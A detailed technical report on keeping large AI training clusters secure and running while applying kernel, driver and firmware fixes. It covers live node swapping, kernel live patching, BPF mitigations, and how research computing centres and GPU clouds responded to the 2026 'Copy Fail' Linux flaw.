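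The figures for 64,000 GPUs and above are projections. Lao and colleagues assumed that the pause would be as short as it was at 1,024 GPUs, and used failure rates from Meta's older research clusters. They project that TrainMover would waste 55% fewer GPU-hours than the best alternative. In the detailed results, that alternative is TrainMover without a warmed-up spare, so the 55% measures the value of the spare more than that of the whole method. The projection also assumes almost nine unexpected failures for each planned stop, so it is little guide to patching.

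Two other systems from 2026 achieved short pauses in smaller tests. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that swaps in a spare node after a failure. At every training step, the system copies each GPU's optimizer state into another node's memory, so the job repeats at most one step. Recovery took 17 seconds on 32 GPUs, 30 seconds on 512, and less than 40 seconds in every test, compared with about 150 seconds for a restart from a checkpoint. Most of the recovery time was spent rebuilding the communication groups, which took longer with more GPUs, so recovery on thousands of GPUs could be slower.

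*LiveR* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed for changes announced in advance, including maintenance. It can also divide the model differently during the switch, so a job with no spare machines could continue on fewer GPUs. On 32 GPUs, it paused training for two to six seconds. In a simulation of 1,024 GPUs, the pause was 11 seconds, compared with 565 for a restart. That restart time is nearly twice what Lao and colleagues measured on the same number of GPUs with a different model, so the simulated advantage may be too large.

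### Does a shorter pause make patching faster?

A shorter pause makes it practical to update fewer nodes at a time. In the earlier example of a two-week rollout on 2,000 nodes, with eight-minute restarts, the best domain size was 40 nodes and the loss was 4%. If each change paused the job for only 20 seconds, the best size would be eight nodes and the loss would be 0.8%.

But with domains that small, each would have only 81 minutes to update, too little for a complete H100 firmware installation. Domains of 18 nodes would have three hours each, with an overhead of about 1.1%. Once swaps are this fast, the speed of the rollout depends mainly on how long the update takes to install and check and how many machines the operator can update at once.

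The spare pool limits that number. Alibaba reserves 6% of its GPUs in each section of its network as spares, according to Lao and colleagues. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google kept some groups of its TPUs free for standbys and rolling maintenance while training Gemini Ultra, but the number of groups isn't public. Each group had 64 chips, or 1.6% of a 4,096-chip system.

To patch a cluster this way, an operator updates the spares, swaps them into the job, updates the machines they replaced, and repeats. The table shows how many rounds that would take if every spare were available.

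| Operator | Machines outside the job | Rounds to replace every machine in the job |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4 spares for 1,024 machines | 256 |
| Alibaba | 6% of GPUs | 16 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | About 7,600 of 24,000 GPUs | 3 |

The Llama 3 figure probably overstates the number of free machines. The run used about 16,000 of the cluster's 24,000 GPUs, but other jobs were probably using many of the rest, since a third of a cluster is far more than is needed to cover failures. An operator would also have to reserve some spares for failures during the rollout, so patching would take more rounds.

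With the proportion of spare machines that Alibaba keeps, 16 swaps of 20 seconds would pause training for about five minutes in total, compared with about two hours for 16 ordinary restarts. On 16,384 H100s, the time saved is worth about $92,000 at the October 2026 rental price. That is a small return on rewriting the training software if the only purpose is to install an occasional patch.

Failures are a much better reason than patches to swap machines during a run, because they stop large runs far more often. Lao and colleagues estimate that on 32,000 GPUs, a single warmed-up spare that cuts recovery from 4.45 minutes to 20 seconds is worth about as much as 2,400 additional GPUs. A lab that adopts live swapping to handle failures can also use it for patches with little extra effort.

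### Removing a whole section of the job

Meta's FT-HSDP method removes thousands of GPUs from a job at once. It divides the job into replicas, each of which trains a complete copy of the model on different data. After each step, the replicas combine their gradients to keep the copies identical. If a machine fails, its whole replica leaves the job and the others continue training.

Letting the replica back in is difficult because the model keeps changing while the replica catches up. In Salpekar and colleagues' design, the returning replica copies the healthy replicas' state directly from their GPUs. If they are about to train step 100, it copies their state from after step 99 and finishes loading while they train. It contributes a gradient of zero to step 100. When all the replicas combine their gradients, it receives the same update as the others, so it has an identical model and can train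 step 101 normally.

NCCL still handles communication within each replica. Meta wrote its own software for communication between replicas. It uses CPUs to manage the connections and can add or remove a replica without restarting everything.

Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs. With the stall cut from ten minutes to three and a failure every 18 minutes, they calculate that effective training time rises from 44% to 80%. In each 18-minute period, the full job trains for eight minutes, everything stops for three, and 11 of the 12 replicas train for seven:

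(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The measured stall totaled about 4 minutes 40 seconds, with about three minutes to remove a replica and another 100 seconds to readmit it. Salpekar and colleagues traced 90 seconds of that to a system that smooths changes in power use and to a software bug. They had a fix for each but hadn't repeated the full-scale test. With the measured stall, effective training time would be about 72%, still far above 44%.

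The benefit also depends on the failure rate. If a failure occurred only every 50 minutes, FT-HSDP would raise effective training time from 80% to about 93%.

When a replica is missing, each step uses less data, which could make the finished model worse. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs, using mixture-of-experts models with three billion active parameters. They removed up to three replicas at a time, for up to 4,000 steps. The models' progress fluctuated for a while, but by the end the models were indistinguishable from normally trained ones, both in how well they predicted text and on separate tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text. Reducing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) while replicas were missing smoothed the fluctuations.

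This is fairly good evidence that the method is safe, but the models were much smaller than those Meta wants to train. The full-scale run was too short to show any effect on the finished model.

### What if a lab patched one replica at a time?

Salpekar and colleagues designed FT-HSDP to handle failures and don't describe using it for updates, so this procedure is an inference from their results. An operator could remove one replica, update its 1,024 servers in parallel, check them, return the replica to the job and start on the next one.

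If each replica is away for three hours, updating all 12 one at a time would take 36 hours, with 11 replicas training for almost all of that time. The lost capacity would equal three hours of training on the whole cluster. Twelve stalls of about three minutes each would add about 36 minutes to that loss. A planned departure might cause a shorter stall, because the system wouldn't have to wait for the 60-second timeout it uses to detect a failure.

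Stopping every machine for three hours and then restarting in ten minutes would lose slightly less training than the rotation and finish patching 33 hours sooner. The rotation doesn't save GPU time, because each machine is out of service for just as long either way.

Like other rolling updates, the rotation protects against a bad update. If an update left the first replica unusable for three days, the lab would lose the equivalent of six hours of training on the whole cluster instead of three days. The lab would also be testing the update under real load on the first replica's 8,192 GPUs, enough to expose many faults that a small test group would miss.

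The quality tests partly support absences this long. At Meta's average of 20 seconds per step, three hours is 540 steps, well below the longest test's 4,000. During the rotation, one replica or another would be missing for about 6,500 steps in a row. The harshest test came close to that, with two absences of 4,000 steps in every 11,000.

### Who uses these methods in production?

Google has used a form of elastic training, in which a job can shrink and grow as machines leave and return. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that when hardware fails, the job continues without the affected slice, a group of TPU chips. Each interruption lasts tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would take ten minutes or more. While the slice recovers, training continues at about 97% of its usual speed.

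*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that that run spanned several systems of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data center. It spent 93.4% of its time computing. Successful changes of size took about half of the remaining 6.6%, and rare failures of the elastic system itself took the other half. A lab that relies on live changes for patching therefore still needs a dependable way to restart from a checkpoint.

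AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also has a method that avoids ordinary restarts by recovering without loading a checkpoint. In December 2025, it announced that it had used this method to train its latest Nova models on tens of thousands of accelerators. In internal studies on 16 to more than 2,000 GPUs, the method cut downtime by over 80%. AWS says recovery takes minutes, so it may be slower than TrainMover's swaps.

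Other large systems still restart the whole job. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes software on Aurora, a US government supercomputer, that starts each training run with spare nodes. When a node fails, the software automatically relaunches the run with a spare in its place.

Loosely synchronized training would make it even easier to take machines out, because separate parts of the job don't have to wait for one another at every step. In Google's version, Decoupled DiLoCo, each part (called a learner) trains its own copy of the model and regularly sends pieces of it to a central program, which merges them with the other learners' work. The program can continue without a missing learner, which can catch up when it returns.

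Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated failures on 1.2 million chips. With eight learners, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for elastic training. The resulting five-billion-parameter models averaged 69.8 and 69.7 on text tests.

Most clusters would gain less than this simulation suggests, because it assumes that each chip fails once a year. At the rate in Meta's 2026 job, a GPU would interrupt training about once every nine and a half years. Even in the simulation, the advantage was smaller with 150,000 chips, at 98% versus 88%.

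There is no public evidence that any lab trains its largest models this way. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. But it describes tight synchronization as highly effective for today's leading models and says Google is exploring alternatives. Lao and colleagues said in a May 2026 version of their paper that they knew of no such system in production at scale. Such a system may still exist, because labs keep many details of their training private.

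### What could prevent a live swap?

Live swapping requires deep changes to the training software. TrainMover adds about 12,000 lines of code, including changes to Megatron-LM, PyTorch (the programming framework underneath it) and NCCL. A lab with its own version of NCCL would have to add NVIDIA's later security fixes to that version and test the result, so live swapping could delay some patches while speeding up others. FT-HSDP needs a full copy of the training state in every replica. To make room, Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moves some of the optimizer state out of GPU memory when it isn't needed.

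Newer hardware requires more GPUs to be swapped at once. A live swap for a switch update in a 72-GPU rack would have to move the entire rack, which has nine times as many GPUs as the largest group TrainMover moved.

A live swap also leaves old and new versions in the same job. Meta's jobs can already run with mixed firmware and driver versions, so a live swap works for most firmware and driver fixes. A CUDA fix would still require restarting all of the job's processes.

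Looser connections between parts of a job might allow larger differences between machines. Douillard, Rush and colleagues mixed two generations of TPU in one run, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest before the team added artificial delays. The model did about as well as one trained with full synchronization. The test was of mixed hardware, but each learner compiles and runs its own program, so different driver versions, and perhaps different containers, could probably work together too. In FT-HSDP, each replica could in principle have its own CUDA version, because NCCL operates only within a replica. A lab would first have to check that the versions produce closely matching gradients, since every replica applies the combined result.

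## Can a security fix be applied without a reboot?

Operators can often protect nodes from a new kernel flaw within a day or two without rebooting them. Live patching replaces flawed code in a running kernel, and a mitigation stops attackers from reaching that code. Neither method helps much with GPU drivers or firmware, so those fixes usually have to wait until the operator drains the node.

### How does live patching work?

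The kernel consists of functions, pieces of code that call one another. A live patch leaves a flawed function in memory but redirects calls to a corrected copy. Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch* describes the process:

1. When developers build the kernel, the compiler leaves a hook near the start of each function that supports redirection.
2. The patch's author puts corrected copies of the flawed functions in a module, a piece of code that a running kernel can load.
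3. When the operator loads the module, the kernel looks up the flawed functions by name and attaches a small handler to their hooks.
4. Each later call reaches the handler, which sends it to the corrected copy before the flawed function has done anything.

Some tasks may be partway through a flawed function when the patch is applied, so the kernel switches tasks to the new code one by one. A sleeping task can switch if it isn't in the middle of a function that the patch replaces. Other tasks switch when they return from the kernel to their own code, and a process that keeps a processor fully busy switches at the next hardware interrupt. The changeover usually takes a few seconds.

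A live kernel patch can fix a flaw without a reboot, but a single stuck task can delay the switch to the patched code indefinitely, and that task keeps using the flawed code in the meantime. The operator can force the switch, but this may harm the system, and the kernel's developers advise planning a reboot afterwards.

Live patching works best for small, self-contained fixes, such as adding a missing check on the size of an input. It is much harder when a fix changes how several functions share data, because the functions must all switch together while none of the old data is in use. A live patch can't change functions that have no usable hook, including those that redirect calls to the new code.

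Copy Fail was simple enough to live patch. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, released a live patch for it, and so did CloudLinux, which makes Linux software for hosting companies.

### Do live patches cover training nodes?

Live patches are available for only some kernels. Ubuntu's *Kernels covered by Livepatch* includes the general-purpose kernel and those for large clouds such as AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, but not the separate kernel that Ubuntu builds for NVIDIA systems. The list covers Arm processors, which NVIDIA's GB200 racks use, only from Ubuntu 26.04 onward.

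A kernel on the general list may not get a patch for every flaw. Ubuntu's notice for Copy Fail covers kernel versions from 4.15 to 6.8 but not 6.17, which is on the list and was also vulnerable.

Ubuntu provides live patches for 9 to 13 months after a covered kernel's release, and then the operator has to upgrade and reboot. A training run of several weeks that starts on a recent kernel could therefore finish without a reboot if every flaw found during the run could be live patched.

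The GPU driver is harder to patch live. Linux can live patch modules as well as the main kernel, and NVIDIA's driver runs partly as a set of modules. But someone would have to write and test a patch for each driver version in use, and Ubuntu's live patches don't include the driver.

### How Cloudflare blocked Copy Fail

A mitigation can be ready sooner than a patch because it doesn't change the flawed code. An operator can disable the module that contains the flaw, restrict a system call (a request from a program to the kernel), or load a small security program that blocks a particular operation. Linux checks that such programs are safe, then runs them inside the kernel using its BPF feature.

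Cloudflare, which runs servers in 330 cities to deliver and protect websites, tried two of these methods on Copy Fail. Arges, Zaman and Islam (2026) explain in *How Cloudflare responded to the "Copy Fail" Linux vulnerability* that most of the company's servers used version 6.12 of the kernel. The main kernel had received the fix a month earlier, but its developers hadn't yet carried it over to 6.12, so Cloudflare's regular updates couldn't have protected those servers.

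On the evening of 29 April, a few hours after Theori published the flaw, Cloudflare tried the recommended mitigation, removing the flawed module, in a test data center. The module gives programs access to the kernel's encryption functions. The attempt failed because other Cloudflare software needed the module, so engineers undid the change and wrote a BPF program overnight.

The program runs whenever software tries to bind a socket, a step that the Copy Fail attack needs. It allows the bind unless the socket leads to the encryption functions. In that case, it allows only software on a list of legitimate users.

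Before turning on the block, Cloudflare's engineers had to know what legitimately used these sockets. They measured use across hundreds of thousands of servers and found within hours that only one internal service needed them. They turned on the block on the evening of 30 April, a little more than a day after the flaw was published.

The reboots took much longer. Cloudflare resumed them on 4 May with a patched kernel, at its normal pace of one cycle every four weeks. It manually rebooted the servers whose turn that week had already passed. At that pace, the last servers would have restarted around the end of May. Cloudflare (2026) published its account on 7 May, before the cycle could have finished.

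Cloudflare could have finished the reboots in less than a month, but its engineers decided to rely on the block while the reboots continued, because each server has to stop serving customers before it restarts. In *Cloudflare’s commitment to CISA Secure-By-Design pledge*, Harris describes how the company first moves public traffic to other servers, then internal traffic. Web servers can stop and restart independently of one another, unlike the nodes of a training job.

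A training cluster has thousands of nodes instead of hundreds of thousands, and they mostly run the same few programs, so a lab with Cloudflare's tools could probably block a similar flaw at least as quickly. But the lab would need to have enabled Linux's support for BPF security programs beforehand, because turning it on requires a reboot.

Even with the block, an attacker who took over the one permitted service could reach the flaw, and an attacker who already had root would keep that access. Cloudflare searched its logs for earlier attacks, but covered only the 48 hours before publication, even though the fix had been public for four weeks. It also checked for altered system files and other signs of lasting access, and found none.

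### What can go wrong with a mitigation?

Some mitigations don't work on every version of Linux. When the University of Tartu in Estonia was protecting its computing center from Copy Fail, UT HPC Center's *Possible temporary service interruptions due to Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability (CVE-2026-31431)* reported that the first published workaround didn't work on Red Hat or SUSE, two common versions of Linux for servers.

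The workaround removes the flawed module, so it can't work where the flawed code is built into the kernel. According to UT HPC Center's *Copy Fail Mitigation (CVE-2026-31431)*, it fails silently on those systems. The published command also discards its error messages, which makes a failure easy to miss. The center's later instructions list SUSE among the systems where the command can work, so SUSE may have been less of a problem than the center first thought.

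On Red Hat systems, operators had to disable the flawed code with a startup setting and then reboot. That means draining a training node twice, first for this mitigation and later for the actual fix. Tartu finished its work in about seven hours, and all its services were affected. It gave users a short test that tries to open the vulnerable encryption function. A lab should run a similar test on every node, because a successful command doesn't prove that the node is safe.

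Mitigations can also disable features that users need. On 17 May, Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre (NSCC) restricted how programs can inspect one another's memory, to block a different kernel flaw, CVE-2026-46333. NSCC's *[Advisory] MPI, Debugger and Profiler Behavior After CVE-2026-46333 Mitigation* (2026) warned of two side effects.

Cray MPICH, which many scientific programs use to communicate, normally lets one process copy data directly from another process's memory on the same node. With that access blocked, jobs would probably have failed or hung, so NSCC switched everyone to a method that could be slightly slower for large messages. Communication between GPUs through NCCL worked as before, so most GPU training would have kept its speed.

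The other side effect could matter more to a training team. Debuggers and profilers that attach to a running program, including NVIDIA's profilers, were likely to stop working. If one process in a training job hangs, engineers may need such a tool to find out why. Restarting the program under the tool's control is more likely to work, but it interrupts the job and may make the fault disappear.

NSCC also applied the mitigation to its ASPIRE 2A+ system as a precaution while it waited for advice from NVIDIA. It planned to keep the restrictions until it patched the kernels in June, so users would lose some of their tools for at least two weeks.

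Removing a mitigation too early is another danger. Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, explains that on the day of publication, Ubuntu sent out an update that disabled the flawed module, and planned another to undo this once fixed kernels were available. A training node that installs updates automatically but doesn't reboot could lose the mitigation while still running the vulnerable kernel. A lab can avoid this by managing the block itself. Together AI's *From 732 bytes to nowhere* describes how a company that rents out GPUs disabled the module across its infrastructure and added checks to keep it disabled after reboots.

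### Can the host kernel change while GPUs keep running?

Linux developers are working on a way to apply security fixes without a reboot on servers that run virtual machines, but it isn't ready for GPU training. The method, called live update, replaces the physical server's kernel while its virtual machines pause. Devices attached to those virtual machines can keep running.

Live update builds on kexec, which starts a new kernel directly from the old one. Kexec skips the slow hardware start-up of a normal reboot, but by itself it resets the devices and loses their state. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers, describe two additions. Kexec Handover, added in Linux 6.16, passes selected areas of memory to the new kernel. The Live Update Orchestrator, added in 6.19, lets programs and parts of the kernel use Kexec Handover to keep their state.

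Google has been deploying the orchestrator in production, mainly to update hosts faster, according to *Live Update Orchestrator "LUO" Merged For Linux 6.19*, a Phoronix news item reposted by LinuxBot. But in mid-2026 the public version of Linux still lacked much of the support for attached devices, and the main parts of that work were still under revision (Tatashin (2026), in *[Hypervisor Live Update] Notes from July 27, 2026*).

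Two of those parts matter most for GPUs. The first, by Matlack (2026), in *[PATCH v7 00/12] PCI*, lets a device keep exchanging data with the server's memory during the update. It doesn't yet support direct transfers between devices, which training nodes use to move data between GPUs and network cards. Matlack tested it with a storage drive and Intel data-moving accelerators, not GPUs.

The second part returns a device to its virtual machine after the update. Sharma (2026), in *[PATCH v5 00/20] vfio/pci*, divides this work into five phases. The July version completes only the first, which still resets the device, so a GPU would lose its share of the model. The second phase removes the reset, and the later ones let the device keep transferring data during the update.

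The program for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference describes similar limits. *Live Update MC* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2026) calls public support "still in its infancy" and mentions preserving a GPU that is running a language model only as a possible future use. Zhu (2026), in *Challenges in Preserving Virtual Networking State and dmabuf across Kexec Live Updates*, says live update can't yet preserve virtual networks or some high-performance memory buffers.

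Even a finished version of live update would solve only part of the problem. It would fix the host's kernel, but each virtual machine has its own kernel, which needs a separate fix. Frontier labs often rent whole physical machines, where the training job may run directly on the host. If a virtual machine pauses for too long, the rest of the job may treat it as failed. In Meta's FT-HSDP system, that happens after 60 seconds.

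### What about firmware?

Firmware is harder to update without downtime. Kexec can't replace the resets and power cycles that activate new firmware, because it skips the start-up stage that loads much of the firmware.

*Extending Memory State Preservation Across Warm Reboots Using KHO/LUO/memfd* (T S M and Bhat, 2026) proposes keeping the contents of a server's memory through a full reboot that includes the firmware. That could shorten recovery after some firmware updates, because the server wouldn't have to reload everything from storage. It wouldn't work for updates to an H100 server's BIOS or GPU tray, which need a cold power cycle that erases memory.

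Even a management-controller update interrupts training, because NVIDIA's procedure requires the GPUs to be idle. Before the update, operators can reduce the risk by limiting which computers can reach the controller over the network.

A kernel mitigation can help protect firmware too. Changing firmware from within a node normally requires root, so blocking a flaw like Copy Fail makes it harder for an ordinary user to tamper with the firmware. The mitigation doesn't help against an attacker who gets in through the management network, or against a GPU flaw that an ordinary program can exploit.

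### What can a lab protect within hours?

The best first response depends on which layer is vulnerable. The table applies if the lab has prepared its tools and, for a new container or live patch, if the fix is ready.

| Layer | Possible within hours | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and CUDA library | Install the fix by restarting the job in a new container | Nothing, unless the fix needs a new driver |
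| Kernel | Load a live patch or block the vulnerable operation | A reboot, if the flaw suits neither method or the lab wants the full update |
| GPU driver | Limit which users and programs can reach the GPUs | The fix, until the GPUs are idle |
| GPU, motherboard and network-card firmware | Limit root access and, for some flaws, access to the device | The fix, until the node drains and restarts |
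| Management controller | Restrict its network access | The fix, until GPU activity stops |

The GPU driver is the hardest layer to protect while a job runs. Training needs the driver, so the lab can't disable it as it could with the encryption module in Copy Fail. A BPF program could in principle allow only the training program to use the GPUs. That would protect against other users on the node, but not against malicious code inside the training job. If AI agents write code that runs on the GPUs, the lab would have to pause those agents until it could drain their nodes and update the driver.

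## How fast were computing clusters patched in the emergencies of 2026?

Computing centers that stopped all their jobs usually had their nodes back in service within a day if a fix was ready. The Ohio Supercomputer Center, which let jobs finish first, needed 11 days. The University of Manchester responded fastest, with a mitigation that protected every compute node about two hours after staff began discussing the flaw.

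Universities and national centers are a good source of evidence because they tell their users about each interruption. Copy Fail came on 29 April 2026, Dirty Frag about a week later, and more kernel flaws through the summer. Centers with similar machines faced the same flaw on the same day and responded differently, so the year is something like a natural experiment. But most of the centers' notices record when users could work again, which can be well before the last node has the fix.

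### Stopping everything

Georgia Tech's *Remediation work for Linux vulnerability* (2026) is the most detailed record of an update that shut down whole clusters. At 3 p.m. on 30 April, with about 90 minutes' warning, the university shut down every server in its Phoenix, Firebird and ICE clusters, which have nearly 2,000 compute nodes. It cancelled the running jobs and refunded the computing time on two of the clusters. ICE and Phoenix were back by 10:10 the next morning. Firebird took longer, and Georgia Tech closed the incident at 12:20 p.m., about 21 hours after the shutdown.

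Staff rebuilt the nodes and checked each cluster before reopening it. The updates mention mitigations as well as fixes, so some nodes may have needed another reboot later to load a fully patched kernel.

The number of machines doesn't seem to determine how long patching takes, because staff can update many at once. Georgia Tech's College of Computing maintains its own Linux machines, "1000+ systems" in total (Georgia Tech, 2026). Its staff started at 8 p.m. on the same day and took 44 hours, leaving some unusual cases for the following Monday, according to a later notice (Georgia Tech, 2026). That is about twice as long for perhaps half as many machines. A likely reason is that a college's teaching, research and infrastructure machines vary more than the nodes of a cluster.

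Other centers finished within a working day. Sigma2's *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026) reports that Norway's Saga, Betzy and Olivia supercomputers were back in production about eight hours after the center restricted access. In February, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich took nine hours to deal with an earlier, unnamed flaw. LRZ told users the day before, in *Security maintenance Thursday 12. February* (2026), to stop their jobs safely if they could, and it cancelled the rest. Texas A&M closed its Launch cluster for emergency updates on 1 December and reopened it in under eight hours, according to ACCESS's *System and Infrastructure Status News* (2026), which covers shared research computers in the US.

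Some computing centers were slower. CHTC, a center at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, shut down its servers on the morning of 30 April and expected to stay offline through the next day or longer (CHTC, 2026). CSC's *Unscheduled service break on Mahti and Puhti* (2026) announced that two Finnish supercomputers would be offline from Friday 15 May to Monday 18 May while staff rebooted every compute node.

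An outage as long as Georgia Tech's would cost a frontier lab about $940,000, the price of renting 16,384 H100s for 21 hours at October 2026 rates.

### When no fix was ready

In July, several centers waited longer for a usable fix than it would have taken to install. LUMI, a large GPU supercomputer in Finland, closed to users on the afternoon of Monday 6 July, though jobs kept running. The next evening, its staff still couldn't estimate when it would reopen. It reopened on Thursday morning, after about 65 hours, and staff rebooted the compute nodes gradually, which ended some running jobs.

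That evening, researchers published another critical Linux flaw. By Friday morning, staff had blocked new jobs so they could install one more patch over the weekend, according to LUMI's *Security maintenance on compute nodes*.

NHR@FAU (2026), a computing center in Erlangen, Germany, took all its systems offline in the same week and built its own patched kernel for AlmaLinux 9, a free version of Linux derived from Red Hat's. It used that kernel to restart jobs on its Helma cluster at 4 p.m. on 9 July and on its Alex cluster two hours later. That morning, it had no estimate of when it could restart systems not running AlmaLinux 9. A frontier lab could also build its own kernel, but it would be the first to test it.

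Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) had the slowest recovery. It shut down every machine running AlmaLinux 9, including all its GPU nodes, until it could install a patch (TUHH, 2026). A new kernel was ready for testing on 8 July, but the cluster also needed an overdue update to Lustre, its shared storage software. On 9 July, another flaw affected the remaining machines. The nodes were available again on 20 July.

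TUHH's outage lasted at least 12 days. It lasted 66 days if it began on 15 May, the date on the notice. But the notice's first update is from 8 July, the week of the closures at LUMI and NHR@FAU, so the shutdown may have begun much later. The overdue storage update shows the risk of postponing all routine maintenance until a training run ends, because an urgent fix may then have to wait for the postponed work.

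In September 2025, staff at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands moved their cluster's nodes from Rocky Linux to AlmaLinux in the middle of a maintenance period because that was the quicker way to patch an urgent kernel flaw (*Hábrók Changelog*, 2025).

### Letting jobs finish

The Ohio Supercomputer Center (OSC) used a rolling update to patch CVE-2026-23111, a flaw in the part of the kernel that filters network traffic. The update began at 3 p.m. on 11 June, according to OSC's *Rolling Reboot for Security Fix* (2026). Staff rebooted the login nodes first and then the compute nodes, without interrupting running jobs. On 17 June, 29 nodes in three clusters still had to reboot. OSC reported the work complete on 22 June, 11 days after it began. If the flaw had been public for more than three days before the update began, the last nodes missed a two-week deadline.

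OSC used the same reboots to update the operating system and to switch two clusters to NVIDIA's open-source kernel modules. Combining the changes avoids draining the nodes again for the driver, but it makes a later fault harder to trace.

A rolling update of this kind depends on a time limit for jobs. If jobs can run for at most seven days, every node becomes free within a week after operators stop starting new ones. OSC had only 29 nodes left to patch after six days, but a training run of several weeks would occupy all its nodes until it ended, leaving them unpatched until then.

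New flaws can also come out before a rolling update is finished. *Addressing Critical Security Issues in Compute Systems* (Love, 2026), an account from the University of Manchester, reports that further kernel flaws appeared late on successive Thursdays in the weeks after Copy Fail. If a new flaw came out every seven days and each rollout took 11 days, some nodes would need a second reboot before others had had their first.

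Advance notice makes draining much easier. On 24 August, UC Davis' *Emergency Slurm update September 2nd* (2026) told users that SchedMD, the company behind the Slurm scheduler, would publish a security fix on 2 September. From then on, the university's scheduler refused to start any job that would still be running on that date. Most nodes could therefore empty before the flaw's details were public, although the university warned that it might cancel jobs already scheduled to run past 2 September. With the same notice, a lab could test its update procedure and choose when to checkpoint, but operators had no such warning of Copy Fail.

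For Copy Fail, some centers took more than a week. Terrascope, a Belgian platform for satellite data, planned to reboot its nodes in small sets on 7 and 8 May. Křenková (2026) reported in *Security Patches for "Copy Fail" and "Copy Fail 2 Dirtyfrag" Vulnerabilities* that the Czech center MetaCentrum had updated and rebooted all the machines it manages by 11 May. That one round of reboots covered both Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, whereas centers that had patched within a day of Copy Fail may have had to reboot twice.

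Clemson University in South Carolina already had maintenance planned for the spring. Its *Spring 2026 Maintenance is Complete!* (2026) lists a kernel update for Copy Fail, mitigations for Dirty Frag and a new GPU driver, all finished by 11 May.

### Blocking the attack first

The clearest comparison is between Penn State and Manchester, whose clusters both had the code affected by Copy Fail built into the kernel, so staff couldn't simply remove a module. Penn State decided to reboot quickly, and its *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026) records that this killed all running jobs.

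Manchester's particle physics group runs jobs for researchers around the world. Love, who helps to manage its cluster, says that the team didn't want to kill jobs "as some did", and that draining some nodes could take days. So the team looked for a BPF program that would block the attack, as Cloudflare's did, and found one that someone else had written. After testing it, they added it to the system that configures their nodes automatically. About two hours after they started discussing the flaw, the program was protecting every compute node, with no downtime. They updated the kernel later.

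Those two hours don't include the time it took the team to learn of the flaw. An advisory reached Love on the Thursday night, a day after publication. Colleagues might have heard sooner, but the university's email system had rejected a forwarded copy of the original advisory as malware.

The team has since made its nodes harder to attack by loading the modules they need at startup and then blocking further changes. Most of the year's kernel flaws were in modules that a compute node doesn't use. But a live patch is itself a module, so these nodes can't load one. A lab that wants both protections would have to find another way to keep unneeded modules out.

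On the night of 29 April, University of Groningen staff closed the access nodes and stopped new jobs from starting. The next day they patched and rebooted the idle nodes. They blocked the vulnerable code on nodes that were still running jobs, which would reboot as soon as those jobs ended. Users could log in again by 4:30 p.m., less than a day after the closure began, but the cluster had less capacity until the last nodes rebooted.

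EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, closed its logins but left jobs running while it waited for official patches (EPFL, *Security Incident*). By the next day, it had checked its system software for tampering, changed its passwords, and begun gradually restarting nodes while preserving the running jobs (EPFL, *Security Update*, 2026).

Closing logins keeps new attackers out but doesn't stop malicious code in a job that has already started. The same concern applies to LUMI, where staff closed the login nodes for three and a half hours on 30 April to patch them while jobs continued on the compute nodes (*login nodes and the web interface are in maintenance mode*). The nodes running those jobs can't have rebooted, so they still needed a mitigation or a live patch.

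### What did GPU clouds do?

Commercial GPU clouds relied mostly on mitigations and left part of the work to their customers. Together AI disabled the vulnerable module across its infrastructure and planned to install the vendors' patches later, starting with clusters that weren't in production. It also planned to keep the module disabled wherever it wasn't needed.

Nebius' *Security Advisory CVE-2026-31431* says the company had already protected the training clusters it manages. Customers who ran their own clusters had to recreate their nodes from an updated image or disable the affected module. For Kubernetes users, Nebius supplied a configuration that automatically disables the module on every node without a reboot. But the configuration's script prints "Mitigation applied" even if it fails to remove the module, so a customer who checks only that message could leave a node exposed.

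Hyperstack's *Security advisory* (2026), published on 30 April, gave customers two commands to run on every virtual machine, one to remove the module and one to blacklist it. Love warns that a blacklist "isn't usually what you want". Blacklisting makes Linux ignore a module's aliases, but programs can still cause the kernel to load the module by name, so the flawed code might return.

The full fix took longer at AWS. In *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026), AWS said that customers would be able to patch clusters in HyperPod, its service for training large models, by 15 May for Copy Fail and by 20 May for Dirty Frag. US federal agencies had to have the Copy Fail fix installed by 15 May, so a customer who waited for AWS might not have been able to start draining nodes until the day of that deadline.

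AWS planned to patch existing resources in its other SageMaker machine-learning services but required HyperPod customers to apply the updates themselves. A lab using HyperPod can therefore choose when to stop its run, but its cluster stays unpatched if the lab misses the bulletin.

Jetstream2, a cloud for US researchers, gave its users less choice. On 28 August it announced that it would update and reboot all the servers hosting its GPU machines within a 12-hour window on 1 September, and restart every running GPU machine. ACCESS lists a similar round of updates in October.

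### Comparing the responses

The table lists the cases with the clearest records. Times run from the start of each center's response unless the row says otherwise.

| Operator | Flaw | Size | Method | Running jobs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRZ | Not named, February | Several clusters | Stop everything | Cancelled | 9 hours |
| Sigma2 | Copy Fail | 3 supercomputers | Restrict access, patch and reboot | Some possibly interrupted | 8 hours |
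| Georgia Tech | Copy Fail | Nearly 2,000 nodes | Stop everything | Cancelled | 21 hours |
| Penn State | Copy Fail | Not given | Reboot everything | Killed | Not given |
| Manchester | Copy Fail | Not given | Block the attack, update the kernel later | Continued | 2 hours to block |
| Groningen | Copy Fail | 1 cluster | Reboot idle nodes, block the attack on busy ones | Continued | Under a day to protect all nodes; reboots took longer |
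| EPFL | Copy Fail | Several clusters | Close logins, then restart nodes gradually | Continued | Partial reopening expected on the second day |
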